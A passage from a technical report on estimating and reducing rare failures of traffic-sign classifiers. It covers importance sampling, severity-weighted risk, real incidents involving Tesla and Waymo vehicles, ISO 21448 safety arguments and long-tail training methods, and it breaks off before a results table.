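This argument is weaker for MicronNet, even though both experiments stopped at 100 points. The MNIST network was small enough for the optimiser to handle directly, so its dominating points were real failures, found in order of likelihood. The MicronNet search ran on $g$ instead. The most likely failures according to $g$ may not be the most likely failures of MicronNet, and the search would miss any region that $g$ never learned, however long it continued. The sign experiment also used 43 starting images, while the MNIST experiment used one. The published algorithm handles one starting image at a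 time, and the papers don't explain how the 100 points were divided, but an even split would leave two or three for each sign.

A tester can check for missed failure regions with little computation by raising the noise until naive sampling finds a few hundred failures, then listing the classifier's wrong answers for each image. If a noisy "speed limit 80" is sometimes read as 60, sometimes as 30 and sometimes as "no passing", there are at least three failure regions, and the importance samples at lower noise should include all of them unless one has become negligible. Another common precaution is to draw a tenth of the samples from the original distribution, which caps every weight at ten, so that a stray failure from a missed region can't ruin the estimate. This is unlikely to find the region, though, since a failure below −4.04 in the one-variable example would turn up only about once in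 370,000 draws.

### Two in a million for which signs?

Even a perfect estimate of this rate would apply only to a narrow set of images. Every test began with an image that MicronNet had read correctly, so the experiment excluded the 1.3% that it misreads without any added noise. The rate is also an average over 43 images, and a single fragile image can greatly raise such an average. If 999 images in 1,000 have a failure rate of two in a million and the last one has a rate of 20%, the average is 202 in a million, about a hundred times the rate for a typical image, but a selection of 43 would most likely leave out the fragile one.

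The precision of the estimate can distract from how much it may depend on the choice of images. In the confusion experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, mild noise raised the error rate by four percentage points, which is 20,000 times the failure rate estimated for MicronNet. The networks differ, and the scale of the noise may too, but the choice of images probably explains much of the difference.

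The experiment also does not measure the failure rate on rare classes. Each class contributed one image, regardless of how often the sign appears on the road. The network had already recognised all 43 images, so the experiment tested noise only on easy examples. Independent pixel noise is also a poor stand-in for blur, rain or dirt, which change neighbouring pixels together.

Importance sampling can deal with rare classes and bad weather in a much simpler way, because there the tester knows in advance where failures are common. Split the inputs into groups, where group $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of all inputs and has failure rate $\mu_k$. Test each group separately and add up the results as $\mu = \sum_k w_k\mu_k$. The best number of tests for each group is proportional to $w_k\sqrt{\mu_k(1-\mu_k)}$, and the total needed is

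$$n = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\sqrt{\mu_k(1-\mu_k)}\right)^2}{\mu^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The invented classifier in the fourfold table has a failure rate of 0.985%. To estimate this rate with a relative error of 10%, naive sampling needs about 10,050 images and sampling by group needs about 2,460. Rare signs make up 17% of the images sampled by group instead of 2%, so the tester also learns more about them. A small pilot test is enough to decide roughly how many images to take from each group. Errors in the pilot mean that sampling by group saves fewer images, but they don't bias the estimate as long as the shares $w_k$ are right. The images still have to show different physical signs.

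### Other estimators

Multi-level splitting avoids the search for dominating points by approaching failure in stages. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applies it to neural networks. Let $s(x)$ be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one, so that the classifier fails when $s$ reaches zero. Choose levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$, with $L_0 = -\infty$. Then

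$$P(s(X) \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\bigl(s(X) \ge L_k \mid s(X) \ge L_{k-1}\bigr)$$

Each factor can be made large enough to estimate with ordinary sampling. The inputs that pass one level become the starting points for the next, where small random changes spread them out again.

If every factor is about 0.1, a rate of two in a million takes between five and six levels. If the samples were independent, about 5,000 per level, or roughly 30,000 in all, would give a relative error of 10%. In practice, the method takes several times more computation, because each new sample requires a number of random steps and remains similar to its starting point. Splitting can also miss a region if all the inputs that survive the early levels happen to lead towards another one.

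Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned splitting into a pass-or-fail test. A network passes if its estimated failure probability is below a critical level. They give guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples, and they ran the test on large networks. A pass-or-fail result may be more useful than a precise estimate to a tester with a fixed requirement.

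Both methods treat the classifier as a black box, although its developer can usually compute the gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the scores. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset) uses these gradients to guide the sampling. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses an adversarial attack to find the failure region. A good attack looks for a small change that makes the network misclassify the image, which is very nearly the definition of a dominating point. The attack runs on the real classifier rather than a stand-in like $g$, and it usually takes seconds, whereas the optimisation took days.

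Tit and Furon report accurate estimates for a variety of models on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. CIFAR-10 images measure 32 × 32 pixels, the same as many sign crops, so the method looks like the natural one to try next on a sign classifier. It depends on the attack succeeding, but a tester could reduce the risk of missing a region by running a separate attack towards each of the other 42 classes. It also can't handle images as large as those in ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs, so the 224-pixel crops used for TS-1M might be too large.

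An attack also allows a quick approximation called the first-order reliability method (FORM), which Tit and Furon compare with their own method. FORM treats the boundary of the failure region as flat and calculates the failure rate from the normal distribution, without any sampling. For example, if the smallest change that causes a failure has length 0.92 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 per pixel, the boundary is 4.6 standard deviations away and the estimated failure rate is about two in a million. This estimate is wrong, possibly by a large factor, if the boundary is curved or there is a second failure region, but it gives a useful first guess at how many samples the real estimate will need.

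The methods from 2025 and 2026 come mostly from outside image classification. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates how often language models fail on tasks they nearly always get right. It uses the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of tests, shifts the sampling distribution towards the ones that failed, and repeats. A share of the samples always comes from the original distribution to keep the importance weights bounded. The method works because the tests are generated from a modest set of parameters and the failures are concentrated in part of that set. A sign tester could do the same with settings such as sign class, blur length, brightness and viewing angle, to cover realistic damage and rare classes together. No such experiment on signs seems to exist yet.

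*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) addresses a weakness in an existing method of this family, which converges quickly when failures are moderately rare but performs worse when they are extremely rare. That method's sampling distribution thins out too fast at the edges, so it produces too few of the inputs that matter. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) targets separate failure regions, where methods that adapt step by step can sample some regions and miss others. Both were developed for engineering reliability problems, and how well they work on inputs with a thousand or more pixel values is an open question. The niching paper also describes naive Monte Carlo as the most robust method because it makes no assumptions about the problem.

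For a small sign classifier, an overnight run of naive sampling is a good first step. At 10,000 images a second, twelve hours cover 432 million images, which is enough for a relative error of 10% at any rate above about one in four million. If the run produces no failures, the rate is below seven in a billion for the chosen images and noise, and the tester's time is probably better spent on harder images than on a more sophisticated estimator.

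## From misread images to danger on the road

To estimate risk from a failure rate, we also need to know how many signs vehicles pass and how much harm results when they misread one. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars passes 500,000 signs a day, or 500 per car. If the classifier misreads two signs in a million, the rate that Arief and colleagues estimated for noisy images, the fleet misreads one sign a day. If a rare class makes up 0.1% of the signs, the fleet passes 500 signs of that class a day. At an error rate of 16%, about what ResNet50 had on the rare classes in TS-1M, it misreads 80 of them.

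For this fleet, eliminating the two-in-a-million failures would prevent one misreading a day, while lowering the error rate on the one rare class from 16% to 15% would prevent five.

### How many misreadings matter

Some misreadings last for a single image and others for the whole approach, and some wrong answers do no harm. The expected harm per day takes account of this for every pair of signs:

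$$H = N \sum_{j} \pi_j \sum_{k \neq j} q_{jk}\, s_{jk}\, h_{jk}$$

Here $N$ is the number of signs the fleet passes in a day, $\pi_j$ is the share of them in class $j$, and $q_{jk}$ is the chance that the classifier labels an image of class $j$ as class $k$. The factor $s_{jk}$ is the chance that the error persists over the track long enough for the vehicle to act on it, and $h_{jk}$ is the harm when the vehicle does.

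The figure of 80 a day assumes that every error persists. If instead a car takes 30 images of each sign, with independent errors, and uses the majority reading, it acts on a wrong reading only if at least 16 of the images are misread. At an error rate of 16%, the chance is about 2.8 in a million, so the whole fleet would act on a wrong reading of the rare sign about once in two years.

But errors on the same sign tend to cluster. Suppose the classifier misreads every image of 10% of the rare signs, perhaps because they are faded or have an unfamiliar design, and 6.7% of the images of the rest. Its error rate per image is still 16%, but the fleet now acts on about 50 wrong readings a day instead of one in two years. A tester therefore also needs to know the share of tracks in which most of the images are misread.

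The cars also pass the same signs repeatedly. In a city with 20,000 signs, the fleet passes each one 25 times a day on average. A single sign that every car misreads adds 25 misreadings a day, far more than the one a day from noise. Such errors are fairly easy to find because they recur in the same place.

### Severity matrices

Mistaking one warning sign for another usually changes little, but some misreadings could lead to a serious crash. A severity matrix rates how serious each misreading would be, with a row for each true sign and a column for each class the network can return. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, filled one in for all the GTSRB classes. Level 2 means a possible serious accident, as when a 30 sign is read as 80. Level 1 means a minor effect that is unlikely to cause an accident. Level 0 means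 no safety risk, as when "pedestrian crossing" is read as "school crossing".

They score the three levels 0, 1 and 10 and compute

$$\text{risk} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} S_{ij}\,P_{ij}$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the score for reading sign $i$ as sign $j$, and $P_{ij}$ is the share of all test images on which the network makes that mistake. The table gives their results for three networks on 6,315 images, half of the GTSRB test set. The total number of errors follows from the accuracy.

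| Network | Accuracy | Errors | Severe (level 2) | Minor (level 1) | No risk (level 0) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 368 | 45 | 155 | 168 | 0.096 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 166 | 20 | 62 | 84 | 0.041 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 118 | 17 | 27 | 74 | 0.031 |

Nearly two thirds of EfficientNetB0's errors carry no risk under this matrix. The network makes 29% fewer errors than VGG16 but only 15% fewer severe ones, a difference of three errors that could easily be due to chance.

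Some entries in the matrix are hard to accept. Gao and colleagues give level 0 to a stop sign read as a danger sign or as "go right", though a car that makes either mistake could drive through the junction without stopping. Their matrix for a second dataset, ArTS, gives level 1 to a stop sign read as "front or right". It would be sounder to write down what the vehicle does for each class, then judge what would happen if it did that at the true sign. Two people could do this separately and then discuss the entries they disagree on.

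The points assigned to each severity level also affect which classifier ranks better. If one classifier makes 10 severe and 100 minor errors and another makes 15 severe and 20 minor errors, then at 10 points per severe error and 1 per minor error, they get 200 and 170 points, and the second is better. At 100 points per severe error, the totals are 1,100 and 1,520, and the first is better. It makes sense to publish the number of errors at each level so that others can apply their own weights.

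Finally, $P_{ij}$ reflects how often each sign occurs in the benchmark. For a fleet, $\pi_i q_{ij}$ should replace it, with the shares $\pi_i$ taken from the roads where the cars drive.

### Conditional value-at-risk

A vehicle can also use the cost of each confusion while it drives. The simplest rule is to choose the reading with the lowest average cost, but an average gives little weight to a small chance of a disaster. Conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance, is the average cost over only the worst outcomes, those that make up a chosen share $\varepsilon$ of the total probability. If the possible costs are $c_1 > c_2 > \dots$ with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, then

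$$\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{v} c_j p_j + c_{v+1}\Bigl(\varepsilon - \sum_{j=1}^{v} p_j\Bigr)\right)$$

where $v$ is the largest number of costs, counted from the top, whose probabilities add up to no more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ this is the ordinary average.

Suppose a blurred image shows an 80 sign with probability 98% and a 30 sign with probability 2%. For illustration, assume that treating a 30 sign as 80 costs €20,000 on average, and that treating an 80 sign as 30 costs €500 because another car may run into the slow one. Driving at 80 then costs €400 on average and driving at 30 costs €490, so 80 is the better choice on average. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, however, the conditional value-at-risk is €4,000 for 80 (0.02 × 20,000 / 0.1) and €500 for 30, so 30 is the better choice by this measure. But choosing 30 means the car slows down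 unnecessarily 98 times in 100.

Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, applied this measure to ten GTSRB signs. They simulated a car's approach in six steps, with resolution rising and random noise falling at each step. A network classified several noisy images per step, and they fitted its outputs with a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one). From this they calculated how likely each class was to have the highest probability. For the costs of confusing one sign with another, they used estimates for traffic violations, such as fines and vehicle damage.

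For each possible reading, the researchers computed the conditional value-at-risk with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and averaged it over the steps so far, with more weight on recent ones. The car acted once the lowest of these averages fell below €10,000. A lower threshold makes the car wait for better images, which leaves it less time to brake. For one sign that was expensive to misread, the car acted only at the last step.

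In a separate comparison without the averaging over steps, choosing the reading with the lowest risk led to the right action nearly 20% more often than choosing the most probable class. On poor images, the lowest-risk reading was often "construction", because the action for that sign was to drive slowly and carefully. Several signs required that same action, so confusing them with one another did not lead to a wrong action.

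This method depends entirely on the classifier's probabilities, so if the classifier is almost certain that a 30 sign is an 80, the calculated risk of driving at 80 is close to zero. The large calibration error that Martínez-Martínez and colleagues measured in heavy rain suggests that this could happen often in bad weather.

The choice of $\varepsilon$ also matters for very rare failures. A failure with a probability of two in a million and a cost of €1 million adds €2 to the average cost. It adds €20 to the conditional value-at-risk at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and €200,000 at $\varepsilon$ = 1 in 100,000. A tester who wants the measure to reflect such failures needs an $\varepsilon$ that small and a good estimate of the failure rate.

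### What maps, repeated views and caution can absorb

A misread sign often has no effect, because the vehicle has other information. Suppose it also has a speed-limit map that is wrong at 2% of signs, and that the map's errors are independent of the classifier's. The classifier misreads 80 of the 500 rare signs that the fleet passes in a day, but the map is also wrong at only 1.6 of those 80 on average.

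Map errors and classifier errors are unlikely to be independent. Road crews put up temporary signs that no map shows, and these signs may be unusual in design, dirty or badly placed. The limits on electronic signs change during the day. A map helps least in these places, where the classifier may also be weakest. If the rare class contains only temporary signs, the map might catch none of the 80 misreadings. A wrong map can also overrule a correct reading.

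Repeated views help when the cause of an error changes during the approach, as sensor noise and motion blur do. They help much less when the cause is the sign itself. For example, a sticker appears in all 30 images, and getting closer doesn't help if the classifier has no class for the sign.

A cautious vehicle can slow down when its readings disagree, and it also detects other cars and pedestrians. If it misses a stop sign but detects a truck coming from the side, it can brake for the truck. This protection is weakest where a sign warns of something the sensors can't yet detect, such as a sharp bend beyond a hill or a one-way street that happens to be empty. Caution can also cause harm. A car that brakes hard on a motorway because it misread a speed limit of 120 as 20 endangers the drivers behind it.

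It is hard to calculate in advance how well these safeguards work, so records of vehicles on real roads are valuable. However, these records cover whole driving systems, and a car can speed past a sign even when its classifier read the sign correctly.

### Tesla and speed limits in Belgium

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, performs most driving tasks while a human driver watches and remains responsible. The Belgian group johanna.be, which campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested it over three days and about 400 km in July 2026. *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), the group's report, states that the car broke the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h road segments and averaged 44 km/h on the segments where it did. In residential zones with a limit of 20 km/h, it broke the limit in 42% of cases. The group cites World Health Organization figures showing that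 a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is almost six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h.

Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that the car's screen showed the system had recognised the signs for a limit of 30, but that it then often displayed a limit of 50. The press coverage, including that article's headline, makes this sound like a failure to read signs, but a test of the classifier on those signs would have counted the readings as correct.

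The cause is not publicly known. Map data may have overridden the camera, or the software may have treated the sign for a 30 zone, which applies until the zone ends, as an ordinary limit that ends at the next junction. Some of the speeding may be deliberate. New Mobility News' *Flanders allows Tesla’s FSD Supervised on public roads* (2026) reports that Sweden's transport agency was surprised that Tesla lets the system exceed posted limits. Such a policy could explain the speed but not the wrong number on the screen.

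Tesla did not comment on the Belgian test. In September 2026, shortly before the group released its results, Tesla published its own study and concluded that cars using FSD keep pace with surrounding traffic and don't speed excessively. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW, which approved the system in April 2026, said it would consider the group's findings. RDW defends its approval in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* and mentions more than 1,000 test runs of its own, but that number alone doesn't show how the system performs in 30 zones.

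The test was short, and a campaign group ran it. But the group also reported that the system behaved carefully towards pedestrians and cyclists, and it published video clips that others can check. The percentages suggest a frequent problem around Brussels, but they don't measure its rate across Europe.

### EU rules on speed assistance

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has needed intelligent speed assistance, which shows the current speed limit and warns a driver who exceeds it. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958 requires the system to show the right limit over at least 90% of the distance in a road test.

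This requirement is much lower than the 99% accuracy on GTSRB, but it covers a harder task. The system has to find the sign, read it, determine whether it applies to the car's lane and detect where the limit ends. If a car just meets the requirement and is driven 15,000 km a year, it could display the wrong limit for 1,500 km of that distance.

Counting by distance has the same weakness as accuracy, because long stretches of road dominate the result. Suppose a 400 km test drive includes twenty 30 km/h zones of 500 metres each, or 10 km in total. A system that gets every one of these zones wrong loses only 2.5 percentage points. A separate result for each speed limit, with every zone counted once, would show the problem clearly.

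According to *Speed limit warning fail* (Hyde, 2026), Thatcham Research, a British test centre funded by insurers, found that the MG ZS displayed the wrong speed limit one time in four. This figure covers only one model, so it can't be applied to speed assistance in general. It also can't be compared directly with the EU's 90%, which is a share of distance rather than of displayed limits. Still, if the car's classifier is anywhere near as accurate as those in this field's benchmarks, most of the wrong limits must have other causes, such as missed signs, old maps or signs meant for another road.

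### Tesla robotaxis in school zones

On 23 September 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) received a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. On 9 October, the agency opened a review of the petition, which covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries and gives no cause for the alleged speeding.

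Opening a review means only that NHTSA will evaluate the claim and decide whether a full investigation is justified. It had not decided by 13 October, when Claims Journal published *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). The allegation is plausible because testers at the University of Queensland (2026) had trouble with school zones and other time-restricted limits during 100 days with FSD. But they drove in a different country with a human supervising the car, so their experience doesn't show what the robotaxis did.

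School-zone speed limits often apply only at certain hours, on school days or while lights flash. Even if a network correctly returns "school zone, 25 miles per hour" for every image, the car can still speed if its software has the wrong school calendar or misses the lights. A rare-sign test would have to include the small plate that lists the hours, which most sign datasets treat as a separate sign or leave out.

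### Waymo cars and school buses

American school buses have a folding arm with a stop sign on it, and drivers must wait while it is out. In October 2025, the US regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry after media reports of driverless Waymo cars passing stopped buses (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). One guess is that the cars failed to recognise the small, unusual stop sign.

Waymo gives a different explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted that December. It says the cars stopped or began to stop for the bus and then drove on too early. Waymo's software is designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release from August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users would do, and the software began to classify the cars as blocking the bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It updated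 all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

The violations continued after the update, and at least one had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils and asked a human remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. This preliminary account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB has not determined the probable cause.

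On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, to determine whether the update had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo considered the update complete. Schools in Austin have recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta have recorded six. Waymo has responded that it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

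Waymo has given a cause for the incidents before the update, but the inquiry has not yet established what caused the later ones. No published finding so far identifies a misread sign as a cause. In the January case, the car did what a cautious system should do with a doubtful reading, but the human safeguard gave the wrong answer. A calculation that relies on a human to catch doubtful cases should therefore include the human's error rate.

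### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

A classifier can misread a sign even when every part of the car is working. The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind, whereas most safety engineering deals with broken parts. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) explains how the standard applies to neural networks. The paper is mainly about networks that find objects in a whole scene, but the same reasoning applies to a sign classifier.

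The standard describes a chain of events in which a triggering condition exposes a weakness in part of the system, that part produces a wrong output, and the output may lead the vehicle to behave hazardously. In one example, the triggering condition is a road sign that requires stopping and looks unlike any in the training data. The network fails to recognise it, and the car doesn't stop. If the network instead mistakes the sign for another that requires stopping, the output is wrong but the car still stops.

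ISO 21448 also classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Developers can address a known hazardous scenario directly, either by changing the system or by no longer using it in those conditions. When Waymo found that its cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed, it restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix, according to NHTSA's recall notice.

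Unknown scenarios are harder because nobody can list them. Abrecht and colleagues point to two clauses of the standard. Clause 11 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from these scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 requires monitoring once the vehicles are in use. Monitoring also catches changes in the world, such as a new type of sign.

Tests for rare failures can reveal unknown triggering conditions, as when a tester finds that a network can't read electronic speed limits. They can also help estimate how often a known condition causes misreadings. Suppose a classifier handles the tracks of 300 different rare signs without one persistent misreading. If those signs are a random sample from the fleet's routes, the rate of persistent misreadings is below 1.0% with 95% confidence. The fleet passes 500 such signs a day, so up to five wrong readings a day are still possible.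 The safety argument must also show that other safeguards catch these errors or that they do little harm.

The Good–Turing method estimates how often sign types missing from a random sample will appear, although it can't identify them. It divides the number of types that occur exactly once in the sample by the total number of signs in it. If 40 types occur once among 100,000 signs from the fleet's routes, the chance that the next sign is of a new type is about 40 in 100,000. For a fleet that passes 500,000 signs a day, that is about 200 encounters a day with types missing from the sample. Most may be harmless information signs, but someone still has to look at them as they turn up to find out.

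Field data can look more convincing than it is. After 30 days, the fleet has passed 15 million signs. If nobody has noticed a dangerous misreading, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper limit of 0.2 dangerous misreadings per million passes. But if those passes involve only 20,000 physical signs, the upper limit on the share of signs that the cars persistently misread is about 150 in a million, even if the signs are a fair sample of those elsewhere. Both limits also assume that someone would have noticed a dangerous misreading. If a car reads a 60 sign as 80 and drives on without incident, the error will go undetected unless the car's readings are compared with a reliable record of the signs.

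The evidence also goes out of date when the software changes. Waymo's cars had a rule against blocking priority vehicles before August 2025, but the trouble began only when a new release changed the predictions the rule relied on. A new classifier could disrupt a map check or a braking rule in the same way. Each release therefore needs the rare-failure tests again, along with some whole-vehicle tests in conditions where the classifier is known to fail.

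## Training a classifier to fail less often on these inputs

A developer can adjust a network to predict rare classes more often, or train it on more examples of rare signs. The adjustment is quick, but it mostly replaces missed rare signs with common signs misclassified as rare. Training on more examples requires images of rare signs, which are scarce by definition. Reducing failures on degraded images also depends on the training images, and the main uncertainty there is whether training on one kind of degradation, such as snow, helps with another, such as rain.

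### Resampling and class weights

Resampling changes how often training uses each class. If class $k$ has $n_k$ images, a common rule draws it with probability

$$s_k = \frac{n_k^{\,q}}{\sum_j n_j^{\,q}}$$

Setting $q = 1$ keeps the natural class frequencies, and $q = 0$ draws all classes equally. On GTSRB, equal drawing gives each of the 43 classes about 912 of the 39,209 draws per pass through the data. Each image in the smallest classes then appears 4.3 times on average, while at most 41% of the images in the largest class appear at all. Each of the smallest classes has 210 training images of only seven physical signs, and resampling adds no new signs.

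*Generalised Balanced Softmax* (Zhu, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes this loss of variety as the main drawback of resampling, because a network needs varied images to learn good features. One way to avoid this is to train the whole network with classes at their natural frequencies, then retrain only the final layer with each class sampled equally often.

Class weighting leaves the draws alone and multiplies the loss on each image by a weight:

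$$L = -w_y \log p_y, \qquad w_y = \frac{N}{K\,n_y}$$

On GTSRB, the class weights range from 0.41 for the largest class to 4.3 for the smallest. In an untrained network, these weights exactly balance the updates that raise each class's score against those that lower it, so rare classes no longer start at a disadvantage.

The effect of class weights can fade later in training. With weights, the gradient for each score is $w_y(p_k - t_k)$, which is close to zero for any weight once the network gives the correct class a probability near one. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) also note in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* that a network with zero training loss remains optimal under any class weights. Large networks trained on GTSRB come close to zero training loss, so class weights may not help them.

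### Logit adjustment

A logit is a class's score before softmax. Logit adjustment subtracts more from the scores of common classes than from those of rare ones, and returns the class with the largest adjusted score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \;\bigl(z_k - \tau \log \pi_k\bigr)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the training data and $\tau$ sets the strength of the adjustment. On GTSRB, $\tau = 1$ raises the smallest class's logit by 2.4 relative to the largest class's. By Bayes' rule, the network's probability for a class is proportional to $P(x \mid k)\,\pi_k$, so dividing by $\pi_k$ leaves $P(x \mid k)$, which ranks the classes as if all signs were equally common. Menon and colleagues show that this gives the best possible macro recall if the network's probabilities are correct.

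The same correction can go into the training loss:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y + \tau\log \pi_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + \tau\log \pi_k}}$$

Training lowers the rare class's score before computing the loss, so the network learns to give that class higher scores. On the road, the vehicle uses the scores without this reduction.

A two-class example shows which errors move. Suppose 100,000 images contain 99,000 common signs and 1,000 rare ones, and that all the evidence in an image comes down to one number $x$. It varies normally with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 for the common sign and around 4 for the rare one. A perfectly calibrated network with adjustment $\tau$ returns the rare sign when

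$$x > 2 + \frac{(1-\tau)\ln 99}{4}$$

| Strength τ | Rare signs missed | Common signs read as rare | All errors | Macro recall | Precision on the rare sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 197 | 81 | 278 | 90.1% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 77 | 497 | 574 | 95.9% | 65% |
| 1 | 23 | 2,252 | 2,275 | 97.7% | 30% |

Raising the adjustment from zero to half strength corrects 120 misclassified rare signs and adds 416 false alarms, about 3.5 per correction. Raising it further to full strength corrects only 54 more and adds about 32 false alarms per correction. Macro recall rises throughout, while the total number of errors increases eightfold.

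Whether this is worth it depends on the harm each error does. With two classes, as *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes, logit adjustment is just a shift of the decision threshold. Once harm counts too, the network should return the rare sign $R$ over the common sign $C$ when

$$\frac{P(x \mid R)}{P(x \mid C)} > \frac{\pi_C}{\pi_R} \times \frac{\text{harm of a false alarm}}{\text{harm of a miss}}$$

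In this example, full adjustment is therefore right only if missing the rare sign does 99 times as much harm as falsely reporting it. Half strength is right for a ratio of about 10, and the low-bridge sign discussed earlier, with a ratio of 50, needs $\tau = 0.85$. The formula uses the class shares on the road, not those in the training data.

In an overconfident network, the gaps between scores are too large and a shift of 2.4 points changes too few answers, so Menon and colleagues tune $\tau$. Zhu and colleagues found that $\tau = 1$, the value theory recommends for unlimited data, did not give the highest average recall on most of the image datasets they tried. Tuning $\tau$ for a single rare sign with a handful of validation images would mostly fit noise, so it makes sense to choose one value for a whole group of rare classes.

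Resampling and logit adjustment correct the same imbalance, so using both can overcorrect. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) compared resampling, logit adjustment and the two combined on photographs in 100 classes, where the largest class had 100 times as many training images as the smallest. All three versions also gave training images new backgrounds. Accuracy on the rare classes was 18.2% with resampling, 26.1% with logit adjustment and 31.4% with both. But using both lowered accuracy on the common classes to 48.7%, from 62.4% with logit adjustment alone, and gave the lowest overall accuracy of the three.

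Of the six losses tested in *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), logit adjustment also had the lowest precision on rare classes, while class weighting raised both precision and recall. That study classified biological cells, and the other experiments used photographs of things other than traffic signs. The methods may well rank differently on signs, but the tradeoff of fewer misses for more false alarms follows from the arithmetic.

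None of these methods trains the network on additional signs. Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on an imbalanced set of photographs and found that its recall on rare classes was nearly twice as high on training images as on test images. Changing a threshold does little to narrow that gap.

### Finding rare signs in unlabelled images

A fleet's recordings often contain more images of a rare sign, but someone has to find them. *Improving traffic sign recognition by active search* (Jaghouar, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2021) uses a weak classifier for the search, trained with a single image of the rare sign. The classifier is run on the unlabelled crops, which are then sorted by the probability it gives to the rare class. People label the top 50 and add them to the training data, and the cycle repeats.

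At this stage the network hardly ever returns the rare class. In one example, none of the crops had a probability above 0.1 for the rare sign, yet 16 of the top 20 showed it. The reason is visible in the softmax formula. Split the rare class's score into its bias $b$ and the part $u(x)$ that depends on the image. Then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{b}\,\frac{e^{u(x)}}{\sum_{j \neq \text{rare}} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

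A strongly negative bias shrinks the odds for every crop by the same factor, so it makes all the probabilities small without changing their order.

Jaghouar and colleagues tested the method on the 25 rarest of 313 sign classes in the Mapillary dataset. The training set had one image of each rare sign, and a pool of 38,284 unlabelled crops contained between four and 50 more of each. Each round used 1,250 labels, 50 per class. The first round found an average of 22 new images per class, so about 44% of the labels went to the signs they were looking for. Random selection found fewer than five per class, as did a standard method that picks the images the network is most uncertain about.

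The F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on the rare classes rose from 0.17 to 0.72 after three rounds of labelling. Those rounds took 3,750 labels, about a tenth of the unlabelled crops. Later rounds added little because the first two had found nearly all the rare signs.

In a test on five classes, the search worked equally well when it started from a Wikipedia drawing of the sign. A developer can therefore search for a sign without having a photograph of it. Two methods designed for learning from very few examples brought no improvement.

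The validation set had only two or three images per rare class, so the 0.72 is informative as an average but almost useless for judging any one sign. People, not a detector, drew the boxes for all the crops. The published pseudocode selects the crops with the lowest probabilities, contrary to the description in the text, so the sort order is worth checking before copying it.

The method favours crops that resemble the images it started from, so a badly faded or unusual version of the sign may never reach the top 50. If test images are found this way, the measured recall will probably be too high. It is better to take test images from an independent source, such as a road authority's list of sign locations.

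### Synthetic signs

When no photographs of a sign exist, software can render images of it. In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) produced 500 images for each of 211 German sign classes, including signs introduced in 2020. They faded the colours of clean drawings, then used a generative network trained on more than 200 worn signs to add realistic dirt and scratches. A 3D renderer placed each sign on a pole under one of 327 lighting environments, and other software added lens blur, motion blur and noise.

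They trained a ConvNeXt network on rendered images and tested it on real ones from GTSRB. The table gives accuracy in percent, including results for CATERED, an older synthetic dataset made with a driving simulator:

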